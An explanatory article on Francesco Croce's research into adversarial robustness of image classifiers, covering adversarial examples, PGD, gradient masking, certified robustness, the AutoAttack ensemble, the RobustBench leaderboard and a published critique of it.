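# Francesco Croce on testing adversarial robustness, from image classifiers to language models

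## Who Francesco Croce is and why robustness is hard to measure

Francesco Croce is an Italian machine learning researcher and an assistant professor at Aalto University in Finland. He works on adversarial robustness, the study of how well models withstand input changes designed to make them fail. He is known largely for showing that defenses against such changes are often far weaker than their inventors reported. He and his co-authors built AutoAttack, a set of attacks for testing defenses, and RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. He later turned to the robustness of language models.

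### Career

Croce studied mathematics at the University of Turin. According to his CV, his bachelor's thesis was about tic-tac-toe on hypercubes and his master's thesis was about estimating generalized Poisson processes. He then did a doctorate in computer science under Matthias Hein at the University of Tübingen, finishing in 2023. (The CV dates its start to September 2017, while Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus* gives 2018.) He interned at DeepMind in London from June to November 2022. His doctoral thesis, on evaluating and improving the robustness of image classifiers, won the 2024 dissertation award of the German Association for Pattern Recognition. From October 2023 he was a postdoctoral researcher with Nicolas Flammarion at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. He started at Aalto in October 2025 and also leads a group at the ELLIS Institute Finland, an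 AI research institute.

An interview from that month, HIIT's *The research puzzle*, begins with two examples of the problem: a sticker on a traffic sign that can make a self-driving car crash, and a few pixels of noise that make a neural network label a dog as a bird. "Why this happens is a mystery," Croce says. He worries that models rely on features that mean little to people and ignore features that matter a great deal to them. He says it is "also a safety and a legal concern" that models solve tasks in odd ways.

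### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They added changes too small for a person to see to test images, and found that they could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily. The changed images also tended to fool other networks, including ones with a different number of layers or different training data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed this mainly to the largely linear behavior of neural networks. When thousands of pixels each shift a little in the worst direction, the small effects add up. Croce's remark suggests that this explanation left much open, and theorists are still working on the problem, for example in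 *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

Whether a model is robust depends on what the attacker can do, so every evaluation needs a threat model, which states what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attack uses the model's internals, while a black-box attack uses only its outputs. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. Given an image x that a classifier correctly assigns to class c, the attacker may submit any valid image z within a fixed distance ε of x. If the classifier's highest score for z belongs to a class other than c, z is an adversarial example.

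The size of the change is usually measured with an lp-norm. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel value, and the l2-norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The choice of norm affects which changes are allowed. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test dataset, have 784 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An l-infinity limit of 0.1 lets the attacker shift every pixel by 0.1, a change with an l2 length of 2.8, but no pixel can go from black to white. An l2 limit of 2.0 rules out that uniform shift but lets the attacker flip four pixels between black and white.

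The most common way to search for adversarial examples is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker picks a loss, a number that grows as the model gives less weight to the right class, and tries to make it as large as possible without leaving the allowed set. Each step has the form

x_new = P(x + η · ∇L(x))

where ∇L(x) is the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), η is the step size, and P is the projection, which takes an image that has left the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. Under an l-infinity limit the attack uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient, so every pixel moves by the same amount, and the projection trims each pixel's total change to at most ε. The attacker repeats this for a fixed number of steps, often from several random starting points.

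The best-known defense, adversarial training, also uses PGD. It generates adversarial examples during training and trains the model on them. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this as two nested problems. The inner problem is to change each training image to make the loss as high as possible. The outer problem is to adjust the model's parameters to lower the loss on those changed images. By Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, this reduces the worst-case loss for continuously differentiable functions, provided the inner step finds the worst case. In practice, the attack only approximates it. Still, Croce and Hein in 2020 counted adversarial training among the few approaches that nobody had defeated.

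### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under every allowed change. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and an attack fools it on 30 of those. The reported robust accuracy is then 60%, but the attack has shown only that the true value is no higher than that. The 30 failures are certain, because the attack found an adversarial example for each. The other 60 images may have no adversarial examples, or the attack may have stopped too early or searched in the wrong place. If a better attack fools the same model on 25 more images, the reported figure falls to 35%.

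Some defenses make robustness harder to measure by spoiling the gradient that the attack follows. Researchers call this gradient masking. Gradient-based attacks then fail even though adversarial examples exist. Croce and Hein show that multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, without changing any of the classifier's decisions. The classifier turns its scores into probabilities, and the standard loss, cross-entropy, depends on the probability of the right class. Larger scores can push that probability so close to 1 that a computer with limited precision rounds the gradient to exactly 0, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow.

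Croce and Hein demonstrated the reverse on a published model for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten classes. Almost every entry of the original model's gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective. After they divided the scores by a constant, the same attack measured the model's weakness much more accurately.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three sources of this kind of trouble: operations without a usable gradient, randomness in the network or its input, and long chains of repeated computation in which gradients vanish or explode. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner developed an attack technique for each source and used these techniques to get around seven of the nine defenses accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. An attack designed for a particular defense is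 called an adaptive attack. Athalye and his co-authors concluded that a defense has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones, which is hard to show by running attacks.

### Proving robustness

The alternative is to prove that no adversarial example exists within the limit. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein worked on this for ReLU networks, a very common type, in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018). A ReLU unit leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. For any image, then, each unit is either on or off, and as long as that pattern stays the same, the network is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. The space of possible images therefore splits into an enormous number of flat-sided regions, with one linear function in each.

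This is useful because distances are easy to compute for linear functions. For a given image, the team computes two distances: d_B, the distance to the edge of the image's region, and d_D, the distance at which the region's linear function would switch to another class. If d_D is smaller, it is the size of the smallest adversarial change. If d_B is smaller, no change below d_B can alter the class. For example, if d_B is 0.2 and d_D is 0.5, changes smaller than 0.2 are provably harmless, but a change of 0.3 may lead into a neighboring region with a different linear function, which the calculation doesn't cover.

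Certificates of this kind give a lower bound on robustness, because an image without one may still be robust. If a method certifies 40 of the 100 images in the earlier example, and 60 are still classified correctly under the best attack, the true robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%.

In ordinary networks the regions are so small that the guarantee is of little use. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein added a penalty to training that applies whenever either distance falls below a chosen threshold, which pushes both boundaries away from the training images. They tested it on four image datasets with attacks and existing certification methods. On MNIST with an l-infinity limit of 0.1, attacks on a convolutional network with adversarial training alone produced errors on only 3.0% of 1,000 images, but the certificates could not rule out an error rate of 100%. With the penalty added, attacks produced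 errors on 3.6% of the images, and the certificates showed that no attack within that limit could raise this rate, so the robust accuracy on those images was 96.4%.

Photographs were much harder. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 2/255 per pixel value, the combined method raised the error on unchanged images from 24.6% to 35.4%, and the certified upper bound on the error under attack was still 54.2%.

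Croce and Hein (2019) pointed out in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* that a guarantee for one norm also gives no useful guarantee for another. They trained networks for the l1-norm (the sum of all pixel changes) and the l-infinity norm together, and proved that guarantees for these two yield one for every norm in between. On MNIST, they certified that their networks' error could not exceed 20.8% against an attacker free to choose among l1, l2 and l-infinity changes. The bound was 99.9% or 100% for every other training method in their comparison.

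Knowing the exact size of the smallest adversarial change also let the researchers check the attacks themselves. For one network that classified German traffic signs, Croce and colleagues knew this size for 12,596 of 12,630 test images. They compared it with the changes found by the Carlini-Wagner attack, then widely considered the best available. On 18.5% of the test images, the attack returned a change at least 10% larger than necessary, and in the worst case the change was 235% larger.

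### The study with Rauber and Hein

That result raised the possibility that published robustness figures were high partly because the attacks used to measure them were weak. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, had already used the geometry of linear regions to build an attack. It beat Carlini-Wagner in 17 of 18 experiments, by up to 9%, but only on small networks. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, made it work on networks with more than 2.5 million units.

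The attack starts from a point that the model already assigns to another class. It samples a random point nearby, identifies the linear region around it, and solves for the smallest adversarial change inside that region. If that change is smaller than the best one so far, the search continues from there. The attack checks up to 400 or 500 regions for each starting point, and the team used between 3 and 15 starting points per image, depending on the dataset. The attack doesn't take gradient steps to increase the loss, so it has no step size that could be chosen badly.

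The team used MNIST, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. For each dataset they trained or obtained three models: one without any defense, one with adversarial training for l2 changes and one with adversarial training for l-infinity changes. They attacked the first 500 test images at five l2 sizes. The competitors were PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, a very fast attack. The most striking numbers come from the MNIST model with l-infinity training, which classified 98.4% of the unchanged images correctly:

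| Attack | Robust accuracy at l2 size 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 94.8% | 93.2% | 91.8% | 90.4% |
| PGD, one start | 92.4% | 88.6% | 81.2% | 75.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 100,000 iterations | 88.8% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 53.8% |
| PGD, 10,000 starts | 87.8% | 74.8% | 53.6% | 24.8% |
| Linear-region attack | 73.6% | 25.8% | 3.2% | 0.4% |

At size 2.0, the defended model was almost as fragile as the undefended one, which the new attack brought down to 0.2%. Someone using the best older attack would have reported that the defended model withstood more than half of all attempts.

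This is an extreme case. The model was trained to resist l-infinity changes but tested with l2 changes, so the result does not refute the robustness it was trained for. On CIFAR-10 the Carlini-Wagner attack was slightly better on average than the linear-region attack, and on the largest networks PGD did about as well. The stronger argument for the linear-region attack is its worst-case performance. In the main experiments it was never more than 5 percentage points above the lowest figure that any attack reached, while each of the others was at least 50 points above it in at least one experiment. A researcher who relies on one of those other attacks can't easily tell whether its result is close to the lowest figure or far above it.

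The attack took 150 hours on a single graphics processor to test 500 CIFAR-10 images, whereas PGD with 10,000 starts took 18 hours at one perturbation size. It also works only on piecewise linear networks. A test that other researchers would run routinely had to be faster and more general. Croce and Hein proposed one, AutoAttack, in 2020, and cited the study with Rauber as evidence that PGD can fail.

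### Work outside robustness

Croce has also worked with Flammarion's group at EPFL on how language models and other networks learn. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model on only the 1,000 longest answers from a set of 52,000. With GPT-4 as judge, it won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 28.3% against the same model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples that people had carefully selected or written. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) put the examples in the prompt instead. They found that the benefit levels off after 10 to 30 examples, with the model still performing worse than fine-tuned ones. Croce had earlier worked with the group, while he was in Tübingen, on sharpness, which is how steeply a network's loss rises when its parameters shift a little. Many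 researchers expected less sharp solutions to do better on new data, but Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) found no reliable correlation in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*.

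## AutoAttack: a fixed set of attacks for testing any defense

AutoAttack is a set of four attacks that anyone can run on an image classifier without choosing any settings. Croce and Hein published it in 2020, when most researchers proposing a defense tested it only with PGD or a weaker attack. Each team also picked its own step size, number of steps and number of restarts, so published results were hard to compare, and a poor choice made a defense look stronger than it was. Guidelines for careful testing existed, but Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow them could get the evaluation wrong.

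### A step size that adjusts itself

PGD normally uses the same step size throughout, and no single size suits all models. Croce and Hein ran PGD with several step sizes on a model that Wang and Zhang had published in 2019. The model still classified 69.6% of the test images correctly when the steps were a tenth of the limit ε, but only 61.0% when they were 2ε. On the adversarially trained model of Madry and colleagues, the longer steps gave the weaker attack. Adding more steps doesn't solve the problem, because the loss tends to level off after a few.

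Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. With a budget of 100 steps, the checks come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, the attack halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The best loss so far hasn't improved since the last check, and the attack didn't halve the step size at that check.

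After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best point it has found and continues from there. The long early steps explore the allowed set, and the later, shorter ones refine the most promising point. Each step keeps a quarter of the previous move, which steadies the search while the steps are long. The user chooses only the total number of steps, and the schedule scales to match.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, using the cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the exceptions were models with gradient masking, where very long steps work as a kind of random search. Auto-PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.0%, only slightly lower than the 54.8% for the strongest version of PGD. Changing the loss as well lowered the average to 48.5%.

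### A loss that ignores scale

PGD's other weak point is the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when the scores are large. Write z_i for the score that the model gives class i (researchers call these scores logits), p_i for the resulting probability, and y for the right class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

(p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ p_i · ∇z_i

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. As p_y approaches 1, every coefficient in this expression approaches 0.

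Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, loss instead:

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong score) / (largest score − third-largest score)

Suppose the scores are 10, 6 and 2, with the right class first. The loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. If all the scores are multiplied by 100, the loss is −400/800, which is still −0.5. With the cross-entropy loss, the original scores give the right class a probability of about 98%, so there is a gradient to follow. After the multiplication, the more likely of the two wrong classes has a probability of about 10^−174. The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about 10^−45, so the computer rounds both wrong probabilities to 0 and the right one to 1, and the gradient vanishes.

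The DLR loss is between −1 and 0 when the model classifies an input correctly, and is positive only when the model is wrong. An older loss by Carlini and Wagner uses only the difference in DLR's numerator, so it depends on the scale of the logits. On individual models, the Carlini-Wagner loss did up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

AutoAttack uses a version of DLR that aims at one chosen wrong class, t. Putting z_t in the numerator would fail when t has the third-largest score. In the example, the loss would be −(10 − 2)/(10 − 2) = −1 and would stay there as the scores changed, so there would be nothing to maximize. Croce and Hein replaced the third-largest score in the denominator with the average of the third and fourth. They run the attack once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. On photographs, the nine targeted runs beat five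 untargeted runs in 35 of 36 cases, once by more than 12 points.

### FAB and Square Attack

Both versions of Auto-PGD look for any adversarial example within the limit. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, the surface where the model switches from one class to another. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, built it on a linear approximation of the model. At the current point x, the estimated distance to the boundary between the right class c and another class l is

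|f_l(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖∇f_l(x) − ∇f_c(x)‖

where f_l and f_c are the two scores, and the norm in the denominator depends on how the attacker measures changes. Multiplying the scores by 100 multiplies both parts of the fraction by 100, so FAB is also unaffected by scale.

FAB picks the nearest boundary and finds the points on it closest to the current image and to the original. It moves to a weighted average of these two points, which keeps the search near the original, and overshoots slightly to cross the boundary. Once the model's answer changes, the attack moves a tenth of the way back toward the original and tries again. Because FAB records the size of the smallest change it finds, a single run gives the robust accuracy for every size limit, whereas PGD needs a new run for each.

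A CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues (2020) shows how much measured robustness can depend on the attack. They reported a robust accuracy of 31.4% under PGD with their own loss, and noted that PGD with cross-entropy was much less effective. When Croce and Hein ran PGD with cross-entropy, robust accuracy was 90.2%. It fell to 12.9% when they divided the model's scores by a million, and to 2.5% with a larger step size. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without any adjustment.

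Unlike FAB, the fourth attack doesn't need gradients. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search, which needs only the model's scores. For l-infinity changes, the attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each color channel by ε at random. It then repeatedly picks a random square and, for each color channel, sets the change inside it to +ε or −ε. It keeps the new square only if the right class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class shrinks. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

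The shape matters because many image classifiers scan the picture with small square filters. For a given number of changed pixels, a square fully covers the most filter positions. On an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the attack needed 73 queries on average, compared with 401 for a version that changed scattered pixels independently.

Square Attack can also beat attacks that use the model's internals. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested l2 changes of size 2.0 on an MNIST model trained against l-infinity changes. The model still classified 59.8% of the images correctly after PGD with 100 random starts, but only 16.7% after a single run of Square Attack. The linear-region attack had revealed the same kind of weakness a few months earlier, but it needed much more computation.

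### Why the attacks have to differ

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy, then Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, then a targeted version of FAB, all with 100 steps per run. It finishes with 5,000 queries of Square Attack. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds, so adding an attack can never make the estimate less accurate. If one attack succeeds on images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another on images 31 to 70, each alone leaves a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they leave 30%.

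The other reason to combine attacks is that each one sometimes fails badly. The table shows results from Croce and Hein for five CIFAR-10 models, with an l-infinity limit of about 8/255. Xiao and colleagues (2020) built one of the five, a classifier whose output jumps abruptly as the input changes. Chan and colleagues (2020) trained another with a penalty on the network's gradients.

| Model | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
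|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Chan and colleagues | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |

FAB left the accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' model at 79.3%, the same as without any attack, so it didn't fool the model on a single image. Square Attack did best on that model because it doesn't need a useful gradient, but it did worst on Chan and colleagues' model. Auto-PGD with DLR was the most dependable of the four attacks, never more than 12 points behind the best individual attack on any model in the study.

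### The 2020 evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 deterministic models, which always give the same answer to the same input. Most came from papers at leading conferences. AutoAttack measured a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one model. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. The exception was a model by Qin and colleagues (2019), where AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published 52.81%. Qin and colleagues had used a test that needed much more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

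The most instructive case in the table is the Wang and Zhang model, which classified 92.8% of unchanged images correctly and had a published robust accuracy of 66.9%. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left its accuracy at 69.62%, so a researcher who ran only that attack would have thought the published figure was sound, or even too low. The full ensemble reduced accuracy to 26.93%. The better step-size rule didn't help much on this model, but the DLR loss and FAB each removed about 40 points on its own.

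The correction also changed how the defenses ranked. This model's published robustness was almost 20 points higher than that of the older model by Madry and colleagues, but under AutoAttack it was 17 points lower. Several other defenses that had been presented as the best available also turned out to be less robust than plain adversarial training. The most robust models were mostly variants of adversarial training, some trained on additional data.

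Zhang and colleagues (2020) had trained an MNIST model with certificates guaranteeing a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so it overestimated the model's robust accuracy by at most 0.64 points. AutoAttack's results on most of the other models could not be checked this way.

Several research teams didn't answer requests for their models or couldn't supply them, so the sample is incomplete. Croce and Hein retrained a few models from published code, and some of the original figures came from only part of the test set, but neither of these could plausibly explain gaps of 30 points.

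Croce and Hein also reported nine results on randomized defenses, which make the model partly random, so the same image can get different answers. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was again lower than the published figure in every case, by more than 10 points in seven cases and more than 25 in three. For one model by Grathwohl and colleagues (2020), robust accuracy fell from 47.6% to 9.9%. Six of the nine results are for that team's models, and Croce and Hein had to extrapolate the published figures from tables in the paper.

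For these models, Croce and Hein changed Auto-PGD to average 20 gradients at each point, which reduced the effect of chance, and Square Attack to judge each change by its average effect over 20 runs of the model. They left FAB out of the ensemble because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can restore the correct classification.

### Attacks on fewer pixels

The original AutoAttack covered l-infinity and l2 changes. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) extended it to the l1-norm, which limits the sum of all pixel changes. This limit favors large changes to a few pixels, so the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1 matters much more.

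No pixel value can change by more than 1, so a step that uses a full l1 limit of 12 must change at least 12 values. Without that restriction, the steepest step would put the entire change into the one value where the loss rises fastest. Earlier attacks projected the image onto the l1 limit first and then clipped values outside the allowed range. If clipping removed 0.8 from one value, that part of the limit could go unused. Croce and Hein derived an exact projection onto both constraints together, which takes about as long to compute. Their l1 version of Auto-PGD also starts by changing a fifth of all pixel values and narrows the selection as it goes.

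Croce and Hein combined l1-APGD with l1 versions of FAB and Square Attack and tested 12 CIFAR-10 models. One model's published robust accuracy of 59.6% fell to 7.6%. A model they had trained with l1-APGD had the highest robust accuracy, 60.3%, though five competing attacks together lowered it to 59.7%. They suspected that the model had slightly overfitted to l1-APGD.

Sparse attacks limit only the number of changed pixels and let each take any color. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) presents CornerSearch, which first tries every pixel in eight extreme colors, with red, green and blue each set to 0 or 1. It ranks these one-pixel changes by their effect, then tests random combinations, drawing more often from the top of the list. This works well on small images, but the first stage alone takes about 400,000 queries for an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

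*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) dropped that stage. The attack starts with a random set of pixels in random extreme colors, swaps some of them at each step, and keeps the swap if it helps. Gradient methods have trouble here because their small continuous steps are poorly suited to choosing whole pixels. On one ImageNet classifier, changing 50 of the 50,176 pixels caused errors on 98.2% of the images, with at most 10,000 queries per image. The best white-box attack under the same limit reached 87.0%, and CornerSearch reached 82.0% on a smaller sample with 600,000 queries. The method also works for patches and for thin frames around an image. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) introduced Sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble that includes Sparse-RS.

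### A minimal test

AutoAttack was still the standard tool for RobustBench in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Stronger and faster alternatives exist. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) presents an attack that is five times faster than AutoAttack on ImageNet and breaks every image AutoAttack does, plus others. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) assembled sets of attacks that match or exceed AutoAttack on most of 13 defenses, judged over a range of change sizes. Some researchers also use a reduced version of AutoAttack to save computing time. The evaluation in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB and uses 40 steps instead of 100, so it misses some borderline images that the full version would break.

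The 2020 paper already contained evidence that the ensemble could miss adversarial examples. AutoAttack measured a robust accuracy of 18.5% for the model of Xiao and colleagues on the full test set, but when Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, they measured 8.0% on 500 images. They wrote that they did not consider AutoAttack the ultimate attack and recommended it as "the minimal test for any new defense."

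## RobustBench: a public ranking of robust models and the dispute over it

RobustBench is a public ranking of image classifiers by their robust accuracy, measured mainly with AutoAttack. It comes with the Model Zoo, a collection of robust models that anyone can load with two lines of code. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the ranking, appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Croce, Maksym Andriushchenko, Vikash Sehwag and Edoardo Debenedetti were its lead authors and contributed equally.

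By then there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which defenses worked. Earlier attempts to track this had fallen short. Two NeurIPS competitions captured only the best defenses at the deadline. The website RobustML relied on outside researchers to submit attacks on published defenses, but they didn't do so often enough. Researchers usually tested new attacks on the same two well-known models. On one of these, the CIFAR-10 model of Madry and colleagues, the two best attacks were only 0.03 percentage points apart.

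Each RobustBench leaderboard has a fixed dataset and threat model. The main one uses CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity limit of 8/255, so an attacker may raise or lower each color value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Others cover l2 changes, the hundred-class dataset CIFAR-100, and ImageNet with a limit of 4/255. The leaderboards for common corruptions such as fog involve no attacker and use average accuracy as the score. To enter, a team must have a public paper and share its model with the organizers, who run the evaluation.

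### Three kinds of excluded model

The benchmark depends on the claim that researchers can measure robustness accurately, mostly without adaptive attacks, if they exclude certain kinds of model. Adaptive attacks take a lot of expert time, and defenses tested with different attacks are hard to compare. Croce and colleagues therefore excluded models that tend to make standard attacks fail without being much more robust.

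RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, such as those that first round each pixel to one of a few levels, so that a tiny change usually has no effect. The gradient then doesn't show an attack how to change the input, and attacks that use only the model's outputs are generally weaker. An attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth function when computing the gradient, but this is hard to standardize because the right replacement depends on the defense. The exclusion has little effect on the ranking, since the organizers knew of no defense that relied only on zero gradients and had competitive robustness.

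RobustBench also excludes randomized models. Averaging the gradient over many runs isn't always enough to attack them, and robust accuracy is harder to define when a model's answer can change from run to run. This exclusion is a greater loss, because randomness can improve robustness and some methods use it to prove that a model is robust.

The remaining restriction excludes models that run an optimization loop whenever they classify an image. Computing a gradient through the loop is very difficult or takes an extreme amount of computation, so attackers usually have to design special losses by hand. The restriction excludes many test-time defenses, which Croce and others later studied separately.

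The organizers acknowledged that these restrictions could bias the leaderboard and said they would lift them if reliable standard tests became available. They chose reliable numbers over including every defense, which is reasonable for a ranking, but a high rank therefore only shows how a model compares with others that AutoAttack can measure well.

### How adaptive attacks enter the ranking

AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of some models that meet all three conditions. The leaderboard therefore shows both the AutoAttack result and the lowest robust accuracy found by any known attack, and ranks models by the lower figure.

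The clearest case is the model of Xiao and colleagues, whose robust accuracy AutoAttack had lowered from a published 52.4% to 18.50%. More than 10 points of that drop came from Square Attack, after the white-box attacks had finished. This is suspicious because an attacker who can see inside the model should do at least as well as one who can't. When the organizers ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. They then added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points compared with the white-box attacks.

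The warning covers only one kind of failure. Other problems arose when researchers added a component to a model that was already robust. For example, inserting an operation called MeanSparse into a finished network seemed to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 42.67% to 44.78%. According to the RobustBench leaderboard, the figure fell to 42.25% under an adapted version of Auto-PGD that computed gradients using a smooth approximation of the operation. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard has three similar cases. In one, the added component was a neural ODE block, which solves a differential equation, and an attacker got around it by reusing adversarial examples made for the original model.

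| Dataset and addition | Original model, lowest known | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, MeanSparse | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| CIFAR-10, MeanSparse on Bartoldson model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, MeanSparse on Peng model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-10, neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, the apparent gain disappeared and the modified model scored slightly lower than the original. Readers who look only at the AutoAttack column will miss this. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calls MeanSparse the most robust model for CIFAR-10, citing its AutoAttack score of 75.28%, although the leaderboard ranks it second.

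### The leaderboard in 2026

These are the top five entries on the main RobustBench leaderboard:

| Rank | Model | Accuracy on unchanged images | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | MeanSparse (2024), added to the model above | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), smaller network | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
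| 4 | Peng and colleagues (2023) | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 5 | Wang and colleagues (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* listed the same model in first place in June 2026. The leaderboard no longer seems up to date with the field, though. Bunzel counted 98 robust models on it in July 2026, all from 2018 to 2024. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks software projects, recorded in September 2025 that the benchmark's code had last changed in March of that year. The leaderboard is also missing a result from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), in which Wu, Song and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 74.97% under AutoAttack, higher than that of the first-place model.

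The best robust accuracy is now almost 30 points above the 44.04% of Madry and colleagues' model, but it is unclear how much of this gain comes from better training methods. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) objects that the entries differ in architecture, training budget and use of synthetic images. On the leaderboard, for example, a 2021 method that used 100 million synthetic images reached 58.50% with a small network, 63.38% with a larger one and 66.10% with the largest.

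Robust models also make more mistakes on unchanged images. The ones on the main leaderboard classify 87.5% of these images correctly on average, which Bunzel found to be 12.0 points below the best ordinary model. The gap is partly due to the stronger architectures of the best ordinary models. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, robust models scored 7.6 points lower on average.

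Croce and colleagues used the Model Zoo to look for other side effects. Most of the l-infinity models were underconfident, meaning that their accuracy was higher than the probabilities they assigned to their answers. The average calibration error, which measures this mismatch, was 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary model. Rescaling the scores removed most of the difference. The robust models were also worse at detecting images unlike anything in their training data. Only some of them made it easier to find out which images they had been trained on, although earlier work had suggested that robust training has this effect.

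### The objection from Lorenz and colleagues

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argued that the benchmark's main setting is unrealistic because AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255 changes images so much that even a simple detector can spot them. They also doubted that results on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels, carry over to larger images.

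They trained networks with an architecture common on the leaderboard, but without any defense. The datasets included CIFAR-10, shrunken ImageNet pictures and celebrity faces. They ran AutoAttack and five other attacks on these networks. Their detector used a Fourier transform, which separates an image into coarse and fine patterns, and passed the strength of each pattern to a simple classifier trained to recognize attacked images. One version of the detector analyzed the image itself, and another analyzed the network's internal activations. An attack counted as a success only if it both fooled the network and got past the detector.

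On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the network on every image, but the best image-based detector detected all of the altered images. DeepFool succeeded on 53.33% of the images and the Carlini-Wagner attack on 42.67%. On ImageNet, AutoAttack's success rate fell from 11.00% to 0.67% as the image size rose from 32 to 128 pixels, while DeepFool's stayed close to 50%.

The main weakness of this comparison is that none of the attacks accounted for the detector. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner look for the smallest change that works, and small changes are also hard to detect. AutoAttack looks for any adversarial example within the limit, and most of its attacks don't try to make the change smaller than the limit allows. Someone attacking a classifier protected by a detector would look for changes that fool both.

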